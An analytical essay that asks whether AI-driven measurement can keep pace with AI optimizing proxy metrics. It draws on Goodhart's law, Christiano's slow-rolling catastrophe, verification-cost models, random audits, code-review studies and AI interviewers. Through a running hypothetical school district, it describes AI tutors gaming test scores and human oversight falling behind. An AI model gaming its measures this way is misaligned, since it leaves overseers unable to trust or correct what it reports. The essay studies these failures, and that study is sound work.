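# Whether AI-assisted measurement can keep pace with AI-driven optimization of outcomes

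## The worry about optimizing what is measured, and the reply that AI measures more

AI-assisted measurement uses artificial intelligence to turn text, images, speech and other records into measures of things such as how much pupils have learned or how poor a village is. AI-driven optimization uses AI to push such measures up or down. An AI system that pursues a number hard enough can raise it without improving what people wanted it to reflect. Some researchers expect this failure to become common and serious as AI grows more capable. Others reply that AI also makes measurement cheap, so people will be able to widen their measures and correct them before the bad ones do much harm.

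### A school district that rewards test scores

Suppose a school district has handed much of its teaching to AI. AI tutors choose each pupil's exercises, and scheduling software sets the hours for each subject and selects which pupils get extra help. The district judges both only by scores on an annual test, keeping the versions that raise scores and dropping the rest.

Parents and the district want children to learn, and to keep what they learn after they leave school. The test score is a proxy for that goal, a measurable quantity that people use in its place. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, write the goal and the proxy as functions. Every possible state *s* of the school system has a true value *G(s)* and a measured value *M(s)*, and whoever is in charge (the "regulator") can act only on *M*. In their simplest case, the regulator sets a threshold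 *c* and permits only states where *M(s)* is at least *c*.

Optimization pressure is how hard and how widely a system searches for ways to raise a measure. Raising the threshold adds to it, as does searching through more states for ones that clear the threshold. A head teacher who tries three reading schemes in a decade exerts far less of it than software that tries thousands of variations every week. People also often ignore even obvious ways to improve a score, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* points out, whereas an AI model does not.

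How good a proxy the test is depends on its validity, the degree to which it captures what it is said to measure. A reading test that children can pass by recognizing the question formats has low validity as a test of reading. Validity is hard to establish for something like learning, which can't be observed directly. In *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review for economists, Dell and Rambachan (2026) return to a 1955 proposal by the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl to check a measure against a whole pattern of expected relationships. A valid reading score should go together with related abilities, such as following an unfamiliar article, be distinct from things like parental income, and behave much the same way from one school to the next.

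The district can also compare scores with ground truth, meaning direct, trusted observations that people use to train or check a more convenient measure. For example, an experienced teacher might spend an hour reading with each of two hundred pupils, or researchers might trace former pupils at age twenty-five. The district uses a test because the first method takes a lot of staff time and the second gives results years later.

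### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking the goal once people use it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. A year later, the psychologist Donald Campbell likewise argued that achievement tests can be useful indicators under normal teaching, but lose that value and distort the teaching when scores become its purpose. This happened without AI in England, where schools judged by the number of pupils reaching grade C in national exams concentrated on children just below that grade.

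Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms, which often occur together.

In the *regressional* case, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. In the simplest model, the score equals true learning plus random noise (*M = G + noise*). If the district compares hundreds of tutoring programs and keeps the top scorer, the winner is probably good and probably also lucky, perhaps because its test was easy or its students were already strong. If half the variance between programs were noise, and true learning and noise were both normally distributed, a program scoring 20 points above average would have an expected true advantage of about 10. Every inexact measure has this problem, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) rates it the easiest of the four to beat, since anyone who knows roughly how large the noise is can discount for it.

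In the *extremal* variant, optimization pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Among ordinary pupils, vocabulary correlates with comprehension, so a test can use vocabulary to estimate comprehension. But a tutor that maximizes vocabulary marks may produce children who know thousands of definitions and have hardly read a book. Past data may not reveal the danger. As *New paper* (2018), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains, very high values are so rare under natural conditions that they can coincide with poor results without noticeably weakening the overall correlation. Its example is basketball, where height helps, but the tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behavior changes sharply as the system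 scales up.

In the *causal* case, someone acts on the measure by a route that bypasses the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's two school examples are both of this kind. In one, a teacher trains general test-taking skill, which is likely to weaken the correlation between two tests that used to agree. In the other, a teacher changes the grades, which moves the measure *M* but not the goal *G*. An AI tutor would repeat the first case across the whole district if it found that an hour spent on exam technique raises marks more than an hour spent on comprehension. The intervention itself breaks the link between measure and goal, even if nobody misunderstands anything.

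In the adversarial case, a second party with its own aims exploits the target. Suppose the company that sells the tutors earns a bonus for every pupil who fails in autumn and passes in spring. It can collect more bonuses by letting more pupils fail in autumn. Manheim and Garrabrant call this pattern a cobra effect, after the story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed the snakes.

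### Christiano's argument

Goodhart's law is older than AI, so showing that AI makes it worse requires a further argument. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), gave one in his 2019 essay "What failure looks like", the first part of which is titled "You get what you measure". *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes that part's central claim, that machine learning will increase people's ability to get what they can measure, and that this "could cause a slow-rolling catastrophe".

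The worry starts from the fact that goals are easier to pursue when they are easy to measure, for a ministry or a firm as much as for a machine. But the disparity is much larger for machine learning, which improves by trial and error and needs a signal to improve against. A good teacher can work towards "understanding" with only a vague sense of what it looks like, while an AI tutor trained on scores gets better at raising scores. As AI becomes more powerful, the argument goes, it will improve the measurable parts of life faster than the rest, and will keep optimizing the measures well past the point where they correlate with what people want.

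Christiano grants that people will notice some of this and, for a while, be able to fix it with better proxies and ad hoc rules against abuse. But he argues that as the systems become more complex, working out the fixes will become too hard for human reasoning. The fixes will then require their own trial and error, which will again optimize for something easy to measure. Kulveit and colleagues cite him on a related point, that people may be unable to oversee AI labor that is too fast, too large in scale, and too complex.

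Officials in the district might find that the tutors teach exam technique, and respond by adding an essay. Two years later they might find that the essays follow a template, and add an interview. Eventually the tutors' methods might become so varied that only another AI system could identify which new question would expose them, and the officials would have to decide how to tell whether that system is any good.

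This could happen without a sudden disaster or a hostile AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe a large-scale version in which the economy appears to thrive by traditional measures while its growth has less and less to do with human needs. In that economy, AI is raising the same figures people would normally check for signs of trouble.

The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from "fixable for a while" to "too hard". It depends on how good people's tools for checking become, and AI improves those tools too.

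### The optimists' replies

One reply comes from history. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, retells the story of George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm in the late 1940s and so made a wide class of optimization problems solvable. Dantzig tried it on his own diet. He collected careful data, then told his wife to feed him whatever the computer prescribed. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

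Dantzig gave a powerful new optimizer a badly specified objective, and no serious harm followed. The post treats this as one of three objections and calls none of them decisive, which seems right. Dantzig could see the fault by reading the menu, but a school district cannot tell from a score report that its pupils have stopped understanding what they read. His patches to the objective never worked, and he avoided harm because he was free to ignore the machine.

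In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) argues that corporations also pursue goals that differ from what people want, with abilities far beyond those of any individual. Corporations cause real problems, but people and organized groups have mostly kept these under control, so anyone who argues that imperfect goals lead to catastrophe has to explain why corporations have not already caused one. Grace concedes one possible answer, that corporations consist of people, who can rein them in. Grace's second argument, which bears more closely on measurement, is that an advanced AI system should be compared with a person equipped with the latest AI tools. An AI agent that makes pictures would have been far faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022, who had image generators. Grace's claim is that the people doing the checking also become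 more capable, not that measurement will become easy.

Others, including Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, do make claims about cost. Buterin's concerns prediction markets, where people bet on an outcome and the price serves as a forecast. He argues that small markets rarely work because no expert will spend hours on an analysis to earn a few hundred dollars, but that AI traders would. Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) quotes him as expecting reasonably good information even from markets with $10 of volume, and foreseeing millions of small markets on minor decisions. Some would be decision markets, which compare options by asking bettors what value some metric would take under each. The district could put every proposed timetable to such a market, though someone would still have to choose the metric.

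Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt propose more tools in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025): AI for forecasting, fact-checking, judging how truthful other AI systems are, and verifying treaties, where an AI inspector might be trusted not to leak what it saw. They generally advise planning for "abundant cognition", when methods that once took far too much labor become practical. An hour-long conversation with every pupil every month would be a modest example. They also care about timing, because speeding up a protective tool by a few months could put it in place before the danger it addresses arrives.

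Economists have already begun to use the cheaper methods. Dell and Rambachan describe language models that code open-ended survey answers and vision models that turn satellite images into fine-grained measures of poverty, deforestation and pollution. Researchers who once took whatever scalable measure they could find now increasingly have to choose among many plausible ones. Dell and Rambachan add that this choice still depends on theory and knowledge of the setting, which AI does not supply.

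Cukier (2025) is more enthusiastic in *The Pulse of the Planet*, an essay for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. Cukier, an editor at *The Economist*, argues that new data can change what people measure as well as how well they measure it. Mobile phone towers exchange signals that weaken in rain, so they can serve as rain gauges in places that have none. Official statistics, by contrast, can be slow and badly wrong. The first estimate was that US output fell 3.8 percent in the last quarter of 2008. The estimate rose to 6.2 percent a month later, and the final figure, in July 2011, was 8.9 percent.

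Kulveit and colleagues are pessimists, but they also want more measurement. They propose tracking AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and they recommend investing in forecasting tools. But they note that many of the systems they worry about have no external reference point for judging how well those systems serve people.

### Five premises

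Together, these pieces form the reply that AI will let people observe much more of what they care about, so they will see when a proxy drifts from the goal and correct it in time. In the district, officials would add monthly AI-led conversations, writing samples and forecasts of how pupils will fare as adults. When the tutors learned to inflate one measure, officials would detect it from the others.

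For that to work, five things have to be true, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, a satellite measure of poverty may be accurate but become unreliable once a government pays officials to improve their results on it.

1. **Breadth.** AI widens what people can measure, and reaches parts of the goal that had no usable measure before. The premise fails if AI mostly makes existing measures cheaper. If a conversation with a pupil told the district nothing about understanding that the test score did not already predict, the new measure would add volume and no breadth.

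2. **Robustness as a target.** The new measures keep their validity when AI systems optimize for them. To refute this, one would train tutors on the interview ratings and find that the ratings climb while trusted teachers, assessing the same children separately, see no improvement.

3. **Pace.** Measurement capacity (how many outcomes people can measure to a given accuracy, and how soon, for a given budget) grows fast enough to catch failures before they do serious damage. It would count against the premise if optimizers regularly wore out a measure before anyone had validated its successor. So would a long feedback delay, the time between an action and the moment its real result can be observed. AI can read a transcript in seconds, but it cannot make a seven-year-old twenty-five.

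4. **Independence.** The measures that do the checking go wrong in different places from the systems they check. If the district's tutor and its examiner are built on the same model, both may accept the same bad explanation of fractions. The premise fails where such correlated errors, mistakes that two measures or models tend to make on the same cases, are so common that a second opinion adds little.

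5. **Bearable cost.** The people measured can live with it. Cukier imagines a modern index of misery built from spending, sleep, facial expressions on street cameras and stress hormones detected by toilets, and concedes that its privacy implications are "frightening" even as it comes close to ground truth. Encryption methods that let analysts compute on data without seeing individual records might soften that. They would not remove reactivity, a change in behavior or in answers caused by being measured. The premise fails if families refuse the conversations, or if children who know that every remark counts stop saying what they do not understand.

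## What it would mean for measurement to keep pace

"Keeping pace" is ambiguous. Suppose a school district's AI tutors teach 100,000 sessions a month, and teachers read 1,000 of the transcripts. A year later the tutors teach a million sessions a month. If keeping pace means checking the same share of outcomes, the teachers now have to read 10,000 transcripts. If it means knowing the overall rate of bad sessions as accurately as before, a random sample of 1,000 is still enough. If it means finding harms before they become hard to undo, the number of transcripts matters less than how soon somebody notices a problem. A tutor that teaches a wrong rule for subtracting fractions does little damage if a teacher spots it within a week, but a lot if nobody does until the children reach algebra.

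People who disagree about pace can both be right, because those who worry often have the share of outcomes in mind, while those who are relaxed tend to think of overall accuracy. Christiano's slow-rolling catastrophe depends mostly on timing, because people can still patch a harm they find early.

### The model of Catalini, Hui and Wu

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make a detailed case that checking will fall behind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can work with broad autonomy across many kinds of task. For every task, their model compares two costs. The cost to automate is what it takes to have an AI system do the task, and it falls quickly as computing power gets cheaper and models improve. The cost to verify is what it takes a person to establish that the result is right. They write it as

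*c_H = w × t_fb / S*

where *w* is an expert's wage, *t_fb* is the feedback delay and *S* is the expert's stock of relevant experience. Higher wages and longer delays make checking more expensive. Experience makes it cheaper, presumably because a veteran can judge from early signs what a novice would have to wait for.

An AI tutor might mark a fractions problem, or choose a reading program for a seven-year-old, for a few cents. If a teacher with experience *S* = 1 earns $60 an hour, or $1 a minute, and can see within a minute whether the marking is right, that check costs $1. The reading program is meant to have the child reading well at twelve, so checking that choice takes five years, or about 2.6 million minutes, and the formula gives $2.6 million. With ten times the experience, the two figures drop to 10 cents and $260,000. If the district will pay at most $5 for a check, it can verify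 the marking but not the choice of program, and no realistic change in pay or training would alter that.

The measurability gap is the share of tasks AI can do affordably minus the share humans can affordably verify. If AI could do 80 percent of the district's tasks and people could verify 30 percent, the gap would be 50 points. This understates the share of AI work that goes unchecked if some of the verifiable tasks are ones AI can't do, such as breaking up a fight in the playground. If a third of them were, only 20 percent of all tasks would be both automated and verifiable, and AI would do 60 percent with no affordable check.

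Catalini and colleagues worry most about those tasks. A firm that deploys AI on them gains at once, while much of the harm from hidden failures falls on other people, so competition favors the firms that check least. They call the result a "hollow economy", in which measured output rises but the real benefit to people does not. Experience may also shrink just as demand for it grows. *When AI Makes Execution Cheap, Verification Captures the Value*, a commentary on the paper, explains that AI takes over the junior work through which people learn to judge, while senior experts who correct AI mistakes produce the data for automating their own jobs. In the formula, this lowers *S* and makes every check more expensive.

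The model also has a term for verification by AI, whose cost falls with the price of computing, as the cost of automation does. If AI could do all the checking, the gap might close without human experts. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* that the researchers regard this as a "tempting shortcut", because an AI checker may share the errors of the system it checks.

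### How well the assumptions hold

Waiting five years to test a child adds little to a school district's wage bill, because the district doesn't pay a teacher to watch the child in the meantime. It pays for perhaps an hour of a teacher's time to test the child at twelve, plus some clerical work to keep track of families that move. The claim that delay multiplies the cost of checking is therefore hard to take literally.

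Delay does cause a lot of harm, but mostly to the people who live with the decision in the meantime. If the district starts 10,000 new pupils on the reading program every year, 50,000 will have started by the time the first group turns twelve. Cheaper examiners would not reduce that number, which depends on how fast the district adopts the program. Delay also slows learning from experience. A teacher who finds out within a minute whether a judgment was right can improve in an afternoon, whereas someone who waits five years between rounds gets about eight rounds in a career. Long delays are therefore bad for verification, as the formula implies, but the formula probably puts the harm in the wrong place.

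Human experience may not remain the bottleneck either. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), the press release for the paper, states that biology fixes the time a human needs to check AI's work. That is roughly true of reading speed, but good tools can cut how much a person needs to read. The commentary *When AI Makes Execution Cheap, Verification Captures the Value* points out that the paper does not show that verification costs will stay fixed, or that AI checking cannot close much of the gap. It predicts that the paper's argument will fail where people can specify the right outcome formally or test it with varied models and outside tools. A program can confirm that 3/4 minus 1/3 is 5/12 without an experienced teacher, but it has no such procedure for checking whether a child has come to like books.

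The paper is theoretical, and no one yet has data that would determine the shape of the two cost curves. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, an AI research newsletter, enjoyed the paper's ideas but suspected that much of the economic formalism was there "for the performance of theory".

*VEX-Bench* (2026), a test in which AI models write false articles and AI agents fact-check them, offers one of the few direct price comparisons. With two cheap models, writing an article cost about 0.1 cents, and checking it cost more than 20 cents. Part of the difference came from web searches, at 2.5 cents each, but the checkers' own computation also cost more than the writing. This is close to a worst case for checking, because refuting a story takes research and inventing one doesn't. The comparison also reflects prices at only one point in time. If both prices halved every year, the ratio would stay the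 same, but checking would eventually cost very little.

Still, a ratio of that size changes what limits the whole process. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical study of discovery by AI, considers a system that verifies every candidate it generates. The number of candidates it can cover is its budget divided by the combined cost of generating and verifying one. If an article costs 0.1 cents to write and 20 cents to check, $100 covers about 497 articles. Making the writing free would raise that only to 500. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) argues that better AI will not remove the imbalance in science, because a better generator lets one person produce many more plausible papers, while a better checker still has to work through each one separately.

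That argument assumes that someone must check every item. It is persuasive for papers, because a reader relies on a particular paper being right, but many purposes don't require checking every item.

### What a random sample can and cannot establish

Sampling is probably the optimists' best answer. Suppose about 2 percent of tutoring sessions go wrong, and the district wants to estimate that rate to within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence. The number of random checks it needs is

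*n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²*

where *p* is the failure rate (0.02), *e* is the margin of error (0.01) and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95 percent confidence. The answer is about 750. The total number of sessions does not appear in the formula, so 750 checks are enough for 100,000 sessions and also for 100 million. If a teacher needs ten minutes and $10 to judge a transcript, the estimate costs $7,500 either way. The share of sessions that anyone checks falls from 0.75 percent to 0.00075 percent, and the district knows the overall rate as well as it ever did.

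Each year, reviewers for Medicare, the US public health insurance program mainly for older people, examine a random sample of claims to see whether payments met the program's rules. *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, puts the improper share at 6.55 percent for fiscal year 2025, or $28.83 billion. CMS says such figures come from a sample of about 37,500 claims. The agency warns that this is not a fraud rate. A claim also counts as an error if the provider fails to send the records, so even a precise estimate measures only what the reviewers check.

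Medicare also shows why a program might want far more than 750 checks. From 1996 to 2002 the sample was only about 6,000 claims, which gave a national rate but no rates for particular contractors or services. The larger sample gives both. In the 2025 figures, the rate was 3.15 percent for hospital inpatient care and 24.12 percent for medical equipment. A district that wanted its one-point margin for each of 40 schools would need about 30,000 checks, assuming similar failure rates. If it ran a thousand versions of the tutor and wanted the same margin for each, it would need 750,000. Higher volume alone hardly changes the number of checks needed, but AI also increases variety, and each variant that might fail in its own way needs its own sample.

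Rare harms are even harder to measure. Suppose that in one session in 100,000 the AI does something seriously bad, such as encouraging a distressed child to hurt themselves. With a million sessions a month, that is ten children a month. If the true rate of a harm is *p*, the chance that *n* random checks all come back clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when *n* is roughly 3/*p*. The district therefore needs about 300,000 clean checks to rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a harm more frequent than 1 in 100,000. With 750 clean checks, it can rule out only harms more frequent than 1 in 250.

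The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a RAND Corporation calculation that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to demonstrate, at 95 percent confidence, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Fatal crashes are easier to detect than bad tutoring because they come to light without anyone auditing the journeys. A large fleet therefore produces evidence just by driving, whereas a bad tutoring session may leave no trace except in the transcript.

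At $10 each, 300,000 checks by teachers would cost $3 million. Cheap AI checking could help most here. At 20 cents a transcript, roughly the fact-checking price in *VEX-Bench*, an AI checker could read them all for $60,000. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent, teachers would have to read about 3,000 transcripts for another $30,000, bringing the total to $90,000, less than a thirtieth of the original sum. But a clean result would then mean only that the AI found nothing. Doubling the sample would make up for an AI that missed half of the harmful sessions at random, but no sample would be large enough to reveal a kind of harm that the AI always missed.

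Sampling does not shorten the delay between an error and its measurement. Medicare's rate for fiscal year 2025 describes claims from July 2023 to June 2024, so a new kind of error could have gone on for a year or more before it appeared in the published figure. Medicare can at least recover an overpayment. The district could estimate to within a point how many of its twelve-year-olds read badly, but it would be too late to change how those children had been taught for the previous five years.

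### Random audits as a deterrent

Checks can also prevent failures, if the people responsible expect to pay for them. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, analyze an authority that pays people according to what they report about themselves and audits some of the reports. Someone who makes a false report collects the payment for it, minus the probability of an audit times the penalty. Lying therefore pays when

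*extra payment from lying > probability of an audit × penalty*

Suppose the company supplying the tutors earns $20 for every pupil it certifies as reading at grade level. If the district audits one certificate in a hundred, the penalty for a false one has to exceed $2,000 to deter cheating. Real penalties vary widely. Das and colleagues mention Chinese fines of five to ten times the turnover from an unlicensed export, and a Virginia rule that toll evaders pay the toll plus a fee of up to $100. If the fee is the full $100, an audit rate of about 5 percent would deter a driver from dodging a $5 toll.

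Deterrence, unlike estimation, depends on the share of cases checked. If the number of certificates grows tenfold and the district still audits the same number, the chance of an audit falls to one in a thousand, and the penalty has to rise to $20,000. If one company produces most of the certificates, the district could instead punish it for a pattern of falsification. If the company falsified 2 percent of its certificates, a random sample of 750 would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing all the false ones. This approach would work much less well against thousands of small suppliers who each falsify a few.

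Das and colleagues find that cheaper audits can only help the authority, which is encouraging if AI can make audits cheaper. They also find that adjusting audits to the latest pattern of reports has no advantage over a fixed policy announced in advance, at least under their assumptions. These include that an audit reliably detects a false report and that the penalty is at least as large as the payment.

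Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) describes an experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Engineers independently estimated what each road should have cost, and Olken compared their estimates with the village's accounts. Officials in some villages were told that the chance of a government audit had risen from 4 percent to 100 percent. According to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, missing spending fell from 27.7 to 19.2 percent, even though many people considered the audit agency itself corrupt. Olken calculates that this reduction more than justified the cost of the audits. But if a guaranteed audit always found the fraud and the penalty always exceeded the gain, almost nothing should have gone missing, and nearly a fifth of the money still did.

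More auditing may also have no visible effect for a while and then a sudden one. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models people who can reach a required score either honestly or by faking one or more of the things it depends on. The chance that an audit exposes them depends on which things they fake, not how much they fake each one. Extra audits therefore change nothing until that kind of faking stops being worthwhile, and then people drop it entirely. They may turn to honest effort or to faking something else. If the district doubled its audits of pupils' essays and saw no change, it could not conclude that audits don't work. If cheating on essays disappeared, it should check whether pupils had started cheating in the interviews instead.

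Audits cannot deter a failure that nobody foresaw. A company whose tutor drifted into teaching exam technique during training may believe its own reports. Audits are also weak where the truth comes out late, since no audit today can establish how a child will read in five years, and the company may no longer exist by then. Audits must also continue if they are to keep deterring. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) models markets where buyers struggle to tell skilled human work from cheap AI output. In that model, evaluators stop checking once it costs more than the expected benefit. Successful deterrence makes stopping more tempting, because audits that keep finding nothing look like a waste of money. Das and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the authority commits to its policy beforehand.

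### Evidence from software development

Software offers some of the best evidence on actual rates, because AI now writes a lot of code and programmers keep records of each step. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

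Hardly anything changed on the date of the order. Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI tools and kept rising as they gained practice, and the company reached its target in the tenth month. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The additional pull requests were larger than before, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

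The downside was in review, where the load per reviewer doubled. Within months of the order, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did. So the company may well have kept checking a similar share of its changes, but with automated review doing more of the checking. The researchers caution that merged pull requests are only a proxy for productivity, and that without random assignment the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

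It matters a great deal how good the new reviewers are, and a larger study offers partial evidence. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects. Under two of the three patterns of AI adoption it identifies, reviews involving AI agents were associated with faster decisions but not better review quality. Faster reviews of the same quality could count as keeping pace if the changes under review were no harder to judge than before, but at He and colleagues' company the changes were getting larger.

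Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, look at what eventually reaches users. Using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, they match each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. They track commits (saved bundles of changes) and releases (packaged versions of a program). Tools that complete code as the developer types raised commits by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140 percent, and agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. The number of projects rose by 50 percent and releases by 30 percent.

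The contrast between 180 and 30 percent is a little unfair. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* notes that the agents that work alone cannot publish releases directly, so the researchers did not estimate their effect on releases. The difference is still large without those agents, with developers producing 140 percent more commits and 30 percent more releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work later in the process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next. An elasticity that low means the two are poor substitutes, so more code is of little use without more people to review, test and finish it. For instance, if a stage gave equal weight to both inputs, unlimited code would raise its output by only 26 percent with human effort unchanged.

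This looks like the bottleneck that Catalini and colleagues predict, though it is not their hollow economy, in which unchecked work would be released anyway. Here much of the work seems to have waited for people, which suggests that human review and finishing work still limited what was released, though imperfectly. New apps became more common in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them, and a growing share of new apps found almost no audience. Either many of the additional apps are poor or users have not yet discovered them, and the data cannot show which.

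Neither study measures how long faults go unnoticed, and some of the most likely faults take a long time to appear. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* cites research from January 2026 finding that code written by AI agents contains more redundancy and more technical debt per change than code written by people. Technical debt is the extra work that a shortcut creates for whoever changes the program later. A reviewer who asks only whether the code works today will approve such code, and a year or two later a programmer has to fix the same mistake in six places.

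## Interviews and surveys run by AI

Samples and audits help with outcomes people already know how to measure. The optimists also expect AI to measure outcomes that had no usable measure before, and interviewing is the most direct example. A conversation can show how a pupil thinks about fractions, while a test shows whether she got a problem right. These conversations used to require a trained adult's time, so few schools held many of them.

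The same limit affects national statistics. OpenResearch's *Can AI help surveys keep up with how people work today* points out that many labor surveys were designed when most people had one stable job. Someone who drives for an app, sells things online and helps in a cousin's shop has to fit all of that into a few fixed categories. OpenResearch ran a pilot to see whether a conversation with an AI would record such work more accurately.

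### How an AI interviewer works

*AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source interviewing system. A researcher first writes an interview guide with main questions grouped by theme and some sample follow-up questions (called probes). Several copies of a language model then run the interview, each with its own narrow task.

Before each main question, one copy of the model checks whether the person has already answered it. If so, another copy rewords the question to reflect what the person said. After each answer, a third copy reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question. The system also checks for signs that the person doesn't want to answer. After each follow-up, it makes a yes-or-no judgment about whether it has asked enough of them, and if so, it moves on to the next main question.

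In the school district, the guide might include a question for every pupil about how to work out 3/4 minus 1/3. One child might write that you take the small numbers from the big ones, and the interviewer would ask which numbers she means. Another might explain common denominators straight away and get no follow-up question.

Every pupil gets the same main question so that the district can compare answers, but the follow-up questions differ from child to child, which makes comparison harder. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) rate the risk by how much freedom the AI has. They consider it low if the AI only switches between text and voice, moderate if it translates or paraphrases, and high if it can write new questions. Writing new questions is also the main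 benefit of an AI interview over an online form.

These systems also fail in ordinary ways. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) reports that in the first round of a telephone trial, the AI and the respondent sometimes each waited for the other to speak.

### Sorting open answers into categories

Researchers have to turn conversations into numbers before they can use them as a measure, usually by assigning each answer to a category in a codebook, such as "subtracts top and bottom separately". A language model can do this if it gets the codebook and the answer. The usual test is whether it agrees with people who code the same answers.

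Raw agreement can mislead, because coders who use one category most of the time will often agree by luck. A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

*κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)*

where *p_o* is the observed rate of agreement and *p_e* is the rate expected by chance. Suppose two coders each mark 95 percent of answers as on topic. If they did so at random, they would still agree 90.5 percent of the time. Actual agreement of 93 percent would then give a kappa of only about 0.26, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

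In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) had two people rate interview answers from 1 to 5. On relevance, the two gave identical scores 93 percent of the time, but a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa was only 0.37 because nearly every answer got a 5. On specificity, they gave identical scores only 53 percent of the time, yet the corrected figure was 0.65, partly because most of their disagreements were by a single point. Even that is just short of the usual minimum for drawing tentative conclusions. If two trained people disagree this much, comparing a model's ratings with those of one person doesn't clearly show whether the model is right, whether or not it agrees with that person.

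*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2025; published in *Survey Research Methods* in August 2026) tested coding answers during the interview. In July 2024, the researchers recruited about 1,800 US adults from a market-research panel and randomly gave each one of three versions of a survey. The questions covered the country's most important problem, the economy, news sources and the person's job. One version was a standard questionnaire. In another, a chatbot put each open answer into a category and asked the person to confirm it. In the third, the chatbot asked for more detail or a more relevant answer.

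The chatbot had the names of the categories but no example answers. Its coding matched the majority of three human coders on 71 percent of answers about news sources, the lowest of any question, and on 91 percent of answers about whether people felt good or bad about the economy, the highest. The chatbot used an old model from the GPT-3 family, so current models would probably score higher.

Another problem they found is less likely to shrink as models improve. When the chatbot proposed a category, respondents accepted it 92 to 96 percent of the time, but human coders agreed with it only 61 to 91 percent of the time. Survey researchers call this tendency to agree "acquiescence". It was clearest for answers that fitted no category. Human coders put 10 to 40 percent of answers under "none of the above", while fewer than 5 percent of respondents chose it. A better model would make fewer wrong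 proposals, but people would presumably still agree with many of those it did make. For example, a nine-year-old may well say yes when a friendly chatbot asks "So you found a common denominator first?", even if the child did something else.

### More words and more information

In the Barari experiment, people who received probes asking for more detail gave more specific answers about the country's main problem and the economy, and explained their reasons more often. Their interviews took six minutes on average instead of three. Probing raised the dropout rate at the first question by 2 to 3 percentage points, and those who finished rated the experience only slightly worse.

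The gain for the sample as a whole is less clear. Barari and colleagues also measured how unusual each person's words were compared with everyone else's. After a probe, this measure did not rise, and on some questions it fell. People said more, but mostly in words other respondents had used. Comparing words is a crude test, since a child can reveal a new misunderstanding in ordinary words. Still, a district might learn more about each pupil this way without learning much about its pupils in general.

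The experiment also provides little evidence on whether the AI stops probing at the right time. The researchers allowed one probe per question, and the chatbot used it on at least 96 percent of answers.

Guven and colleagues randomly assigned university students to a text chat with either an AI or a human interviewer about times when the students had needed academic help. Both kinds of interviewer used the same interface and guide. Two people with some interviewing experience conducted the human-led chats. The AI ran on a small open model with 7 billion parameters, which the researchers could host themselves. On the first day, the AI repeated questions and once produced long passages unrelated to the interview, so the researchers discarded that day's four AI interviews and fixed the system. That left 41 interviews.

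The AI and human interviews took about equally long, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and collected roughly 65 percent more text, mostly because software composes a question faster than a person can type one. Answers to individual questions were longer with the human interviewers, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction. Almost all answers were on topic in both groups. The researchers found no difference in how specific the answers were, but with so few students they could not rule out a gap of up to three quarters of a point on the five-point scale, which would be large.

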